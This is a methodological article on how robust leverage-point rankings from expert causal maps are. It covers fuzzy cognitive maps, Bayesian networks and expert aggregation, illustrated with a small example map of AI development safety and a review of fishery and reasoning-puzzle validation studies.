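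However, all five patterns involve undetected flaws, which nobody can record at the time. Without that factor, the map has only four factors and two testable patterns, and 2 of its 24 shuffles (8.3%) imply the same two patterns. The test could then no longer falsify the map at the 5% level, no matter how much data somebody collected about testing, oversight, race pressure and accidents.

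## Does the ranking survive redrawing or recalculating the map?

Two analysts can draw different maps from the same experts' beliefs. One might draw a single arrow from testing to undetected flaws, while the other adds the steps in between. They may also choose different squashing functions or make different errors in recording the experts' probabilities. If these differences change the ranking, it isn't repeatable, even when the experts are right about every cause.

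### Five drawings of one system

In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) drew one system in five ways and ranked its factors each time. In the original diagram, the body mass index (BMI) that a group regards as normal influences how much its members eat and exercise, and their BMI then influences what the group regards as normal. One feedback loop runs through eating and the other through exercise.

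Each of the other four drawings follows from a choice that a careful analyst could defend:

- Add the steps between people's habits and their BMI, such as the energy they take in and use up each day.
- Add those steps and also the quantities needed to calculate them, which are age, height and weight.
- Merge eating and exercise into one factor, "healthy weight-related behaviour", which turns the two loops into one.
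- Remove the gap between a person's BMI and ideal BMI, because it is only one number minus another, and draw arrows from both numbers instead.

The last change does not alter the diagram's meaning. Crielaard and colleagues show that simulation models built from the original and the changed diagram would give identical results.

They ranked the factors by two common measures for causal loop diagrams. A factor's betweenness centrality is the share of the shortest chains between pairs of other factors that pass through it. Its closeness centrality is higher when fewer arrows separate it from the rest of the map. Each measure can be calculated with or without regard to the direction of the arrows, so each drawing had four rankings.

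Only six factors appeared in all five drawings, so the researchers focused on those. Three of the four rankings changed from one drawing to another. For example, the group's norm ranked above individual BMI by betweenness in the original diagram, but below it once the researchers added the intermediate steps. A government that followed the first ranking might run a community-wide campaign about healthy eating, while one that followed the second might help individuals change their diets.

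When closeness was calculated along the arrows, the same factor ranked highest among the six shared factors in every drawing except the one with merged loops. Crielaard and colleagues suspect that this stability was a coincidence and that another set of drawings might favour a different measure. Ignoring the arrows' direction also changed the results. The directed and undirected versions of betweenness agreed for only two of the five drawings, and the two versions of closeness agreed for none.

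This test used one small diagram, so it can't show how often rankings change in practice. But the redrawings were plausible, and an earlier paper on the same system had already made the first two.

Crielaard and colleagues found 29 papers that used network measures to pick leverage points from causal loop diagrams, 22 of them published between 2021 and 2023. Some used the results to give advice on controlling malaria or on access to urban waterways. The approach is attractive because the software is easy to use, needs no data or modelling expertise, and always produces a ranking. *Mapping determinants of alternative protein food intake across 13 European countries*, published in 2026, picks factors with high eigenvector, closeness and betweenness scores as leverage points in 17 maps.

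Readers often can't tell how a causal loop diagram was made. *Strengthening a weak link* reviewed 72 articles that contain them. Only 44% fully met the standard for describing their methods in plain language, 38% made the methods clear overall, and 25% fully identified the sources of the causal links. Someone testing whether a published ranking survives redrawing would often not know which choices to vary.

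### Six conflicts with what the diagrams mean

Crielaard and colleagues also argue that betweenness and closeness would be unsuitable even if they gave stable rankings, because both measures come from the study of networks such as friendships and because they conflict with causal diagrams in six ways.

One reason measures can conflict is that some ignore the direction of influence. If race pressure and oversight both affect testing, such a measure also counts a path from race pressure through testing to oversight, although influence doesn't flow along it.

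The measures also don't account for whether a link is positive or negative. A factor may increase two others when people want only one of them to rise, so it can rank first and still be useless as a lever.

Both measures assume that influence takes the shortest path, but a change in a causal system spreads along every available path at once and may loop back to strengthen or weaken itself.

The ranking measures treat all factors as alike except for their position, although a change in society may affect people's cells more strongly or quickly than a change in their cells affects society. The measures also assume that factors don't overlap. A diagram of the food system might include both global marketing and special offers in a local supermarket, but if the offers are part of the marketing, changing one also changes the other. "Race pressure" and "investor pressure" could overlap in the same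 way on a map of AI development.

Finally, the measures score one factor at a time, so they don't show whether the effects of changing two high-ranking factors would add up or cancel out.

On the example map, closeness depends on which way the analyst counts. For each factor, the table shows the total number of arrows on the shortest paths between it and the other four. A smaller total means a higher rank.

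| Factor | Arrows from it to the others | Arrows from the others to it |
|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | 7 | 10 |
| Serious accidents | 8 | 9 |
| Undetected flaws | 9 | 8 |
| Testing | 10 | 7 |
| Race pressure | 10 | 10 |

Oversight ranks first by the outward count, which identifies influential factors, and ties for last by the inward count, which identifies factors that others influence. Crielaard and colleagues warn that the closeness function in NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, uses the inward count. An analyst who used the function unchanged would rank testing first and oversight tied for last. Betweenness hardly separates the factors, since race pressure scores zero and the other four tie.

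### Splitting one arrow into several

Rankings based on strengths also change with the level of detail. Suppose an analyst adds the factor "flaws found" between testing and undetected flaws, and the experts say that testing strongly increases the flaws found and that finding flaws strongly reduces the undetected ones. The two new arrows get the highest strengths on the scale, 0.9 and −0.9, so their product is −0.81, while the single arrow they replace had a strength of −0.9. Under the linear rule, testing's effect on accidents shrinks from 0.54 to 0.49 and oversight's from 0.42 to 0.38, although the experts' beliefs haven't changed.

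That split doesn't change the ranking, because every factor except undetected flaws acts through the same arrow. Splitting an arrow that only some factors use can change it. Suppose the analyst replaces the arrow from oversight to testing with three arrows: from oversight to new rules, from rules to audits, and from audits to testing. The experts consider each link average, so each gets a strength of 0.6, the same as the original arrow.

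| Factor clamped at 1 | Original map | Testing–flaws arrow split in two | Oversight–testing arrow split in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected flaws | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Testing | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
| Public oversight | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.21 |
| Race pressure | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

Oversight now ranks below race pressure because the analyst drew regulation in more detail than competition. This could easily happen with a real group. A regulation specialist would probably know the steps between a law and a company's testing, and a factor drawn with more steps would look weaker.

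An analyst could avoid the problem by choosing strengths whose product matches the original arrow, but the example map's scale allows only 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and no three of these multiply to 0.6. Matching the product also works only under the linear rule. If each half of the testing–flaws arrow had a strength of about 0.95, testing's effect under tanh would still fall from 0.41 to 0.35, because the extra step applies tanh once more and compresses the result further.

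The other methods are less sensitive to these splits. The final MICMAC order of the original five factors is the same in all three drawings. In the Bayesian network, the experts can check a split against their earlier answers. Suppose the new factor is whether testers find every serious flaw. The experts already gave undetected flaws a probability of 0.1 after thorough testing and 0.5 after poor testing, so they should give the new factor probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Testing's swing then stays at 0.10. Experts have no similar check for a strength of 0.9, because it has no meaning outside the map.

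### Changing the squashing function

Penn, Knight and colleagues (2013), in *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, varied both the drawing and the function for the map of the Humber region's bio-based economy. At a second session, participants agreed on changes to their original map and described two alternative causal structures. The researchers ran all the structures with a linear function and a sigmoid function. The results were broadly similar, but some differed significantly. The researchers recommend checking a map by running it with several functions. They also see the calculation mainly as a way for participants to find out whether their own beliefs are consistent, which doesn't require a definitive ranking.

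Analysts have some evidence to guide the choice of function. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) cites comparisons in which continuous functions did better than those with only two or three levels, and the sigmoid did best. But a function that does well in these comparisons may not rank leverage points well, and an analyst who chooses the sigmoid still has to set its slope and offset.

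Making the curve steeper can by itself erase a ranking. Osoba and Kosko note that a steep enough logistic curve behaves much like an on/off threshold, and the same is true of tanh. Suppose the analyst multiplies every total in the example map by 5 before applying tanh. Clamping undetected flaws, testing or oversight at 1 then changes accidents by 0.995 in each case, so the three factors, which had a clear order, are now tied. With race pressure clamped at 1, the map never settles, and accidents alternate between four steps at 0.995 and four steps at 0.20.

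*Dynamics of Classical Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2024) proves conditions under which a map with a sigmoid or tanh function has exactly one fixed point. With the standard logistic curve, the example map easily met the condition described earlier, with a value of 1.5 against a limit of 4. Making the curve five times steeper has the same effect on the calculation as making every strength five times larger, so the value would rise to about 7.6 and the guarantee of a single fixed point would no longer apply.

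### Errors in the probabilities

A Bayesian network has no squashing function, but it needs many probabilities that experts can't give precisely. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments from 1996 that tested how much this imprecision affects the diagnosis of liver and bile diseases. The researchers took three networks of 42, 146 and 245 factors from a larger medical network and added random errors to the probabilities.

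The researchers introduced large errors by converting each probability *p* to the logarithm of its odds, log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. At the lowest level, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They made 270 noisy networks and compared them with the three originals on simulated patients, in 291,200 runs.

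More noise lowered the average probability that the networks gave to patients' correct diagnoses, but surprisingly little given the size of the errors. Errors in the links from diseases to symptoms lowered this probability most, mainly by making the networks miss diseases that were present. Errors in the disease rates, or in the chance of a symptom without any of the listed causes, lowered it sharply at the highest noise level.

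Henrion and colleagues give two main explanations. With enough symptoms and test results, the correct probability of a disease is often close to 0 or 1, and even large errors in the inputs barely change it. Averaging also hides errors that balance out. Suppose 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One network always gives a probability of 70%, while another gives 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both give the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.58, because the second network's answers also average 70%.

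Neither explanation is very reassuring for rare catastrophes. Analysts can't keep examining symptoms until the answer is nearly certain, and they won't have thousands of AI catastrophes over which to average the results. The scoring rule also works poorly for rare events. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100, a network that assigned exactly that probability would score 0.98 on average, while one that assigned a probability of zero would score 0.99.

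In the example network, a single error as large as those the diagnostic networks tolerated would reverse the advice. Experts put the probability of an accident at 0.05 when a system has no undetected flaws. Multiplying the odds by ten raises this to 0.34, above the 0.30 for systems with undetected flaws. The network would then imply that undetected flaws prevent accidents and that testing causes them. The overall probability of an accident would rise from 0.13 to 0.33.

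Whatever probabilities the experts give, flaws rank at least as high as testing, and testing at least as high as oversight and race pressure, as with the value of information. Errors in the probabilities can reverse only the order of oversight and race pressure. For example, raising the probability of thorough testing under low race pressure and weak oversight from 0.6 to 0.9 puts race pressure ahead, with a swing of 0.051 to oversight's 0.042. When a ranking is insensitive to the probabilities, the map's arrows may already have determined it.

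### Screening large diagrams

Several research groups have tried to choose leverage points from a diagram more systematically. *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework* presents a method for large causal loop diagrams that have not been turned into simulations. It combines the influence and dependence scores from structural matrix analysis with a version of eigenvector centrality that counts incoming arrows. The analyst looks for the smallest group of factors that accounts for most of the total eigenvector score, then checks which feedback loops they belong to. The method works with or without link strengths supplied by stakeholders.

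Testing, undetected flaws and serious accidents hold 69% of the total eigenvector score on the example map without strengths. This group includes the outcome itself and leaves out oversight because the score is based on incoming arrows, which identify the factors where influence collects. The influence scores could bring oversight back in. The framework's stated purpose is to produce hypotheses for later simulation, not to prove from a diagram alone that a leverage point exists. Tests on a large diagram are still under way.

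*Fuzzy Causal Loop Diagrams* (Dortmans, Bocsárdi and Kaymak, 2026) estimates causal strengths for diagrams that have none, using a modified random walk, a process that moves from factor to factor along the arrows. In tests on two diagrams, the strengths were stable, and the resulting leverage points largely matched those from the original diagrams. But the strengths come from the pattern of arrows, so they add no new evidence about how strong each cause is. The match also doesn't show that either set of leverage points is right.

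In *The Qualitative Systems Exploration Model (QSEM)*, Hulme, Radley, Crielaard and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure meant to make the choice of leverage points traceable. Working with participants throughout, analysts classify the factors, select loops of interest and look for known patterns of loops. The team have used the procedure in a government project on diets and food systems, but leave testing its robustness and consistency to future work. The written record at least lets a second analyst find the step where two rankings diverge.

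### Simulating many possible strengths

*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* addresses this more directly by running the map with many possible strengths and reporting how much the ranking varies. The user labels each factor as a stock, a constant or something that follows immediately from other factors, and the software turns the diagram into a simulation over time. Besides these labels, it needs only the arrows and their signs. For each run, the software draws every arrow's strength at random, between zero and a chosen maximum for plus arrows and between zero and the negative of that maximum for minus arrows. The default is 100 runs.

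Users can narrow the range for an arrow they know more about and add cases where one factor changes the effect of another. They can also set how far each factor could realistically move, so the ranking can reflect feasible change as well as strength. The maximum strength is still a judgement, and setting it too high can produce impossible values in the simulation.

In a comparison based on a single diagram, the method's results matched those of a simulation model built from data more closely than centrality measures did. The method also helped separate high-ranked from low-ranked leverage points. This is encouraging, but the data-based model used the same diagram and labels, so the comparison tested whether random strengths can stand in for measured ones. An arrow missing from the diagram would be missing from both models.

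A simplified version of the idea works on the example map. It keeps the arrows and signs, draws each strength at random between 0 and 1, and uses the linear rule. Undetected flaws rank first in about 96% of runs. Oversight ranks first in the other 4%, because it affects testing through two paths whose strengths can add up to more than 1. Testing ranks above oversight in three-quarters of runs. A regulator can see from this that the evidence for choosing testing over oversight is moderate, which a single ranking would not show.

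The result still depends on how the map is drawn. If the analyst adds one intermediate factor between oversight and testing and picks both new strengths at random, oversight ranks above testing in only about 7% of runs instead of 25%. Oversight itself has not changed, only the number of arrows, so an honest range requires varying the map as well as the strengths.

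## Does the ranking depend on which experts are asked, and how?

Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004), in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared two ways of eliciting causal maps. In the pairwise procedure, participants considered two factors at a time and judged whether one affects the other, much as in structural matrix analysis. In the freehand procedure, they drew the map themselves. The pairwise procedure produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it harder, less engaging and less representative.

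Asking experts about every pair of factors can remind them of links they had forgotten, but it can also prompt them to invent some, so a more elaborate map isn't necessarily better. Suppose an expert draws the example map freehand, and someone then asks whether race pressure directly affects undetected flaws. The expert says yes, because hurried developers write worse code, and gives the arrow an average strength of 0.6. Under the linear rule, race pressure's effect on accidents rises from 0.27 to 0.57, while oversight's becomes −0.53 and testing's −0.51. Undetected flaws still rank first, but the extra arrow reverses the order of the other three factors.

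### Who is invited

Expert panels have no standard size. *Developing an eMental health monitoring module for older mourners*, which used eight clinical experts, notes that fuzzy cognitive mapping studies range from three participants to 376 individual maps. It also cites the view that choosing experts carefully matters more than having many of them.

The choice of experts matters most when groups of them disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose everyone accepts the example map except for the arrow from oversight to race pressure. Some experts give it −0.3 because they think rules slow everybody down, and others give it +0.3 because they expect developers to rush releases before the rules take effect. A panel of only the first group would put oversight's effect on accidents at −0.42, while a panel of only the second would put it at −0.23, ranking oversight below race pressure. If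 the organisers average the answers of a ten-person panel, race pressure narrowly overtakes oversight once eight members expect a rush. Recruiting mainly from AI companies might therefore produce a different ranking from recruiting mainly from regulators.

Some researchers check whether their results depend on how much weight each expert gets. *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study the Barriers to the Adoption* (2019) used DEMATEL to analyse what holds back autonomous vehicles. Its 18 experts had different amounts of experience, so weighting them equally was questionable, and the researchers repeated the calculation in six scenarios with other weights. The number of strong influences, originally 17, changed only a little. But they called an influence strong if it was more than one standard deviation above the average, so the threshold changed with the scores, and a similar number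 might exceed it under almost any weights. Reweighting a panel also can't show what experts who weren't invited would have said.

### Supplied or free factors

In most fuzzy cognitive mapping studies, participants choose the factors themselves, according to *Evaluating poverty alleviation strategies in a developing country*. This suits systems that researchers don't yet understand well. Supplying a list of factors is faster and gives researchers more control, but it collects a narrower range of knowledge and lets the researchers' own view of the system shape the answers.

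If experts choose from a fixed list of factors, a factor missing from the list can't be ranked. If they name their own factors, the analyst has to decide whether one expert's "race pressure" is the same as another's "commercial incentives". Merging the two combines both experts' arrows, while keeping them separate can split the effect, so that neither ranks as high as the merged factor would.

### Drawing alone or together

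Vo, Poole and Courtney (2002), in *Comparing Methods of Incorporating Multiple Perspectives into Collective Maps*, used three methods to combine one small team's views on how the growth of Houston's infrastructure affects residents' quality of life into a group map. Seven people first made their own maps. The researchers merged these into one map and made another by picking out the feedback loops. Five of the seven also drew a map together in a workshop that took about an hour.

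| Method | Factors | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Merging all individual maps | 39 | 193 |
| Workshop | 38 | 57 |
| Feedback loops only | 16 | 32 |

Only 51 of the 193 links in the merged map appeared in more than one person's map, although all seven people had worked on the same project. Any ranking based on counting links would depend heavily on the method.

The participants rated the workshop map highest for describing the problem, at just over 7 out of 10, against about 6.5 for the merged map and nearly 6 for the loops. But only six of them gave usable ratings, and their favourites split three, two and one. In a later chapter, *An Empirical Comparison of Collective Causal Mapping Approaches* (2005), the same researchers concluded that merging did best at the group level and the loop method at the organisational level. These studies compared maps with one another and with people's opinions,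 so they can't show which method finds the real causes.

Working together also puts pressure on people to agree. *Causal knowledge engineering* (2024), a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that meeting experts separately avoided some of the agreement that comes from politeness or haste. But workshops of three to eight people are sometimes the only practical way to get a broad range of advice. According to the study, good methods for pooling answers to well-defined questions fail when the question is what causes what. One reason may be that whether an arrow belongs on the map depends on what else the map includes. For example, a direct arrow from testing to accidents is reasonable if the map has no factor for flaws, but may count the same effect twice if it does.

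### Interviews or texts

Axelrod's coders built maps from documents, which lets an analyst include people who would never attend a workshop. But readers don't always agree about which causal links a text contains. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters chose the better of two causal annotations of a text. All the raters agreed on only half of the samples, although each was 90.5% consistent with their own earlier choices.

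Speakers also leave links out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) measured how often this happens when people talk about AI risk. It used transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke down each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third reconciled the results. The premises were current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the guest had not stated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

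A coder who recorded only what the guests said would miss the 32.3% of causal claims that were unstated, and these may well be the ones that seem too obvious to mention. If someone describing the example map never says that flaws cause accidents, no factor in the map affects accidents and there is nothing to rank. An interviewer can ask about the missing link, but someone working from a transcript has to infer it, so the map partly reflects that person's beliefs.

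### Signs or strengths

Osoba and Kosko point out that experts agree more readily on the sign of a causal link than on its strength. The strengths a single expert assigns can also change from day to day. An expert can say with some confidence that testing reduces flaws, but choosing between −0.6 and −0.7 for that link is harder because neither number corresponds to anything the expert can measure.

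Asking experts only for the sign of each link should make their answers more repeatable, but it discards information that the ranking may need. Osoba and Kosko compared their map of US-China relations with a version whose strengths were all −1, 0 or 1, and the two gave similar long-run patterns. But the factors in their map were only on or off, so a change in strength had no effect unless it moved a factor's total input across the threshold.

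The example map is more sensitive. If every arrow has full strength, the linear rule gives oversight an effect of −2 on accidents, compared with 1 for flaws and −1 for testing. Oversight moves from third place to first because its two paths to testing now add up to 2. With race pressure clamped at 1, accidents alternate indefinitely between four steps at 1 and four steps at 0. Under tanh, the original order returns, but testing and oversight almost tie, at −0.64 and −0.63.

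### Further rounds and ways of combining answers

Another round with the experts helps to clear up misunderstandings about what a factor means, but it may do little when they disagree about causes. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together in a structured way for months, but their views converged little.

The organisers then have to combine answers that still differ. *How to Combine Models?* (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for fuzzy cognitive maps. It keeps every arrow that any participant drew and averages its strength over only the participants who drew it. Kosko's version of averaging counts a missing arrow as zero. Other rules keep an arrow only if a majority of participants, or all of them, drew it.

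Suppose two of three experts draw the original example map and the third adds the arrow from race pressure to flaws. The table shows the effects on accidents under the linear rule.

| Factor clamped at 1 | Missing arrow ignored | Missing arrow counted as zero | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected flaws | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Testing | −0.51 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Public oversight | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
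| Race pressure | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.27 |

If the analyst ignores missing arrows, one expert's opinion reverses the order of three factors, but under the other two rules the order stays the same. Two analysts could therefore both say they averaged the experts' maps and publish different rankings.

Schuerkamp and colleagues warn that the usual method can carry one person's mistake into the group's map. Their example is an expert who wrongly believes that exercise makes people eat enough extra food to outweigh its benefits. A majority rule would remove that mistake, but it would also remove a correct link that only one expert had noticed. A majority rule can also leave a map with no feedback loops even though every participant drew a loop. Schuerkamp and colleagues reviewed eight alternatives to the usual method and found that researchers had compared only two with it.

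### Does averaging more experts help?

Osoba and Kosko argue that averaging works better as the number of experts grows. They rely on the strong law of large numbers, under which the average of many independent draws from one population settles on that population's average if the variance is finite. They point out that averaging may not help if the answers include extreme enough outliers. This isn't a concern for strengths between −1 and 1, because their variance is always finite.

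A more serious limit is that, as the sample grows, the average approaches what experts as a group believe. If most AI researchers wrongly thought that oversight eased the race between developers, a larger sample would only estimate that mistaken belief more precisely.

The law also requires the experts to be roughly independent. Osoba and Kosko say that the combined map may still be representative if their answers are somewhat correlated, but experts who read the same papers and remember the same incidents probably share some errors. Suppose each expert's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of *m* answers then has an error variance of

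σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*)

Adding experts reduces the error specific to each expert but not the error they share. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, the average of a hundred experts is only about as precise as the average of three independent ones.

Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, propose weighting experts differently for each question. They borrow a test from the law of evidence, under which evidence is relevant if it bears on the matter in dispute and tends to make a fact more or less probable. In their method, an expert on the subject gets more weight the further their answer is from the pooled answer.

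The reweighting rule was tested on seven artificial experts, made by randomly altering a 13-factor map of stroke risk. In a simulation of aging, the original pooled map settled into a state without stroke risk, while the reweighted map settled into a cycle in which stroke risk kept returning, which is clearly the better answer. But the rule gives more weight to experts who disagree with the pool, so it can't distinguish an expert who knows something the others have missed from one who is wrong. The expert that began with half of the total weight ended with between 8% and 13%, probably because an expert that dominates the pool differs least from it.

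Clamping each factor in turn also creates a problem for rankings. Each clamp amounts to a separate question, so the method could use one mix of experts to score testing and another to score oversight.

### What experts on AI risk disagree about

Averaging makes most sense when experts differ because of random errors. Koçak and colleagues' results suggest that disagreements about AI risk are more structured than random errors. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and the models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then used the models to search each contradictory pair for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

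About two-thirds of the roots were causal claims (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%). Both were less common among the speakers' premises in general, at 28.6% and 10.7%. Current facts made up 19% of the roots and values 11.1%.

In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun was optimistic and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was pessimistic. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is a forecast, and about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, which is a causal question.

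The two sides would probably disagree about which arrows to draw as well as how strong they are. The pessimists' arguments centred on loss of control, and 12 speakers warned of a superintelligence pursuing goals that have no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others argued that AI systems lack harmful drives because they come from human design rather than evolution. A map made by experts from only one side would leave out much of what the other side would include.

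Forecasts are hard to put on a causal map, because an arrow doesn't show how fast AI will advance. LeCun and Yampolskiy could in principle draw the same arrows and still expect different outcomes. A Bayesian network could record part of this disagreement as different probabilities for a factor with no causes on the map, such as rapid progress in AI.

The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and they talk more about science and technology than a panel of regulators might. The percentages also depend partly on how the models classified the disagreements. Still, the guests disagree about the things a causal map is supposed to record, so it is risky to treat one panel's map as the view of the field.

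### Language models in place of experts

Language models can draw maps much faster than people. Panda and colleagues compared one of Gemini's maps with a person's map of the same text, a single paragraph about AI hallucinations and online misinformation from the Kissinger essay. Gemini's map had five factors and six arrows, and the person's had four factors and five arrows. On the four factors the maps shared, both settled into the same two-step cycle.

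This test is small. Four on/off factors have only 16 possible combinations, so two maps could easily end in the same short cycle. For the whole essay, the number of factors depended on the instructions as well as the model. Without step-by-step instructions, Gemini found 12 factors instead of 15, and ChatGPT found 24 instead of 20.

Two maps can match exactly in long-run behaviour and still identify different leverage points. The example map and the version with an extra arrow from race pressure to flaws both return to their usual levels after a one-off change, but they give opposite rankings of testing, oversight and race pressure.

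In their study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross replaced the whole panel with one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach consensus on every item. The model then played a panel of stakeholders, who chose a pathway by weighing criteria such as public acceptance against the speed of building infrastructure. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words and let a reader trace the argument behind any score, which few human workshops allow.

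Five characters played by one model are unlikely to make independent errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, their average would be hardly more precise than one answer. Ross and Ross suggest using different models to play the experts. That might help, but those models have probably learned from much of the same text. Simulated panels are more useful for testing repeatability, because researchers can easily rerun them with different wording or roles and see whether the ranking changes.

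If a model and a person draw similar maps of the same essay, that shows they read it in a similar way, but it isn't evidence that Kissinger and his co-authors were right about AI. Agreement is stronger evidence when the map-makers used different sources. If engineers working from incident reports and economists working from company records both ranked testing above oversight, a shared mistake would be a less likely explanation, though still possible.

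## Have expert-drawn maps been accurate where they could be checked?

Map-makers who use different sources can still share a mistake, and only a comparison with something other than their opinions can reveal it. Researchers have made few such comparisons. In one, the oesophageal cancer network matched the recorded stage for 85% of patients, but a network can diagnose well without showing the effect of changing one of its factors. The strictest test would change a map's top-ranked factor in the real world and check whether the outcome moved as far as the experts expected. Tests so far have checked only smaller parts of this.

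### Anglers' maps of a pike fishery

Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, tested whether people who fish and manage lakes could together produce a map as good as one from scientists. In the study, 218 anglers, club managers and fisheries managers from angling clubs in north-western Germany each drew a fuzzy cognitive map of what affects the number of northern pike. All received the same list of factors, such as fishing pressure and habitat quality, and could add their own. Seventeen fishery scientists did the same exercise, and the researchers averaged the scientists' maps to make a reference. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), reprints the study in full.

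The researchers compared two maps by dropping every arrow weaker than 0.33, then calculating what share of the arrows left in either map appeared in both. The combined map of all 218 people matched the scientists' map on about 70% of strong arrows. Maps from a single group, such as anglers alone, matched on 53% to 63%, and maps made of random arrows matched on about 30%. The researchers also ran the maps through 10,000 scenarios in which they held randomly chosen factors at fixed values. On average, the combined map's results were closer to those of the scientists' map than any single group's were.

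The benchmark was therefore another expert map, and nobody compared either map with pike numbers in a lake. Aminpour and colleagues accept that the benchmark doesn't necessarily represent the best known science. German anglers also have to take a 30-hour course, which covers aquatic ecology and fisheries management, before they can get a licence. If the scientists and the course teachers shared a mistaken belief, comparing the maps would not reveal it.

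Two maps with a 70% match can also rank factors differently. In the example map, five of the six arrows are stronger than 0.33. If a second panel drew the same map but added an arrow of 0.6 from race pressure to undetected flaws, the two maps would share five of their six strong arrows, a match of 83%. The added arrow would still reverse the order of testing, oversight and race pressure.

The study's most useful finding for anybody organising a panel is that adding people can make the combined map less accurate. When the researchers averaged everybody's maps in one step, the error relative to the scientists' map grew with the sample size, but it shrank when they averaged within each group first and then took the median of the groups' maps. Aminpour Mohammadabadi attributes the difference to biases that members of a group share, such as anglers' overemphasis on fishing pressure and managers'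 overemphasis on habitat.

The averaging rule may also be part of the reason. The one-step method ignored missing arrows, so each extra participant could add arrows that nobody else had drawn. Taking the median of three groups removes any arrow that appears in only one group's map. A panel on AI risk that combined engineers, economists and regulators in one step could have the same problem.

### Other fishery maps

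The dissertation's next study was on the striped bass fishery in Massachusetts. Thirteen recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and eight managers drew maps online, and a panel of scientists rated the pooled maps without knowing who had drawn them. The panel preferred the map that combined all three groups to the maps from single groups. For the revised version, published in 2021, the researchers also simulated many virtual groups and compared their maps with a model for managing the whole ecosystem. The maps from diverse groups came closer to the model. The model is a firmer benchmark than a panel's ratings, but it is not a record of what happened to the fish.

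In another study, of fishing communities along the Atlantic coast of the United States, Aminpour Mohammadabadi reports a "perfect match" between people's perceptions of climate change, the changes in behaviour that their maps predicted, and recorded patterns of climate disturbance. This comparison did include measurements, but they showed where the climate had changed, while the changes in fishing behaviour were still predictions.

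### Reasoning puzzles with known answers

If a puzzle has a correct answer, a map can be tested against that answer instead of against a second expert map. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded several teams to build software that would help analysts reason better. One result was BARD, a web application that small groups use to build a Bayesian network. Members choose factors, draw arrows and enter probabilities in steps. At each step, they must publish their own work before they can see anyone else's. They then write a report on their conclusions.

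Korb, Nyberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 256 participants, reported in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). They assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Everyone received some training and had five weeks to solve three puzzles, one framed as a cyberattack investigation. Markers awarded points for correct probabilities and for explaining the reasons behind them.

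One puzzle required "explaining away", which people find hard. In the example network, an accident raises the probability of undetected flaws from 0.31 to 0.73. If investigators then find that something unrelated to flaws was enough to cause the accident, the probability should fall back to 0.31. People often don't lower it far enough, but a Bayesian network makes the full correction automatically.

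The table shows this trial alongside two earlier ones by the same team. The effect size, Glass's delta, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the comparison group's scores. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Trial | Comparison | Share of points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARD without teamwork | Individuals with BARD against individuals with Microsoft Word | 48% against 32% | 0.8 |
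| Feedback on arrows only | Each person's network before and after seeing others' | not scored this way | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Full BARD | Teams with BARD against individuals with Google's software | 41% against 17% | 1.4 to 2.2 |

The full trial did not include teams without BARD, so its results don't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of teamwork. About half of the participants in each arm dropped out before the end. Dropouts also caused IARPA's own larger trial of the systems to fail, and it produced no usable statistics. But the effect in the completed trial appeared in all three puzzles and is probably too large for dropouts to explain.

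The more important limit is that the puzzles stated the probabilities, so participants had to combine them correctly but didn't have to know anything about the world. Korb and colleagues compare the network to a calculator, which prevents mistakes in arithmetic but not in the numbers people enter. They say future trials must test participants' own probability estimates. The results are good evidence that experts should use a network to work out what their beliefs imply, but they are no evidence that those beliefs are right.

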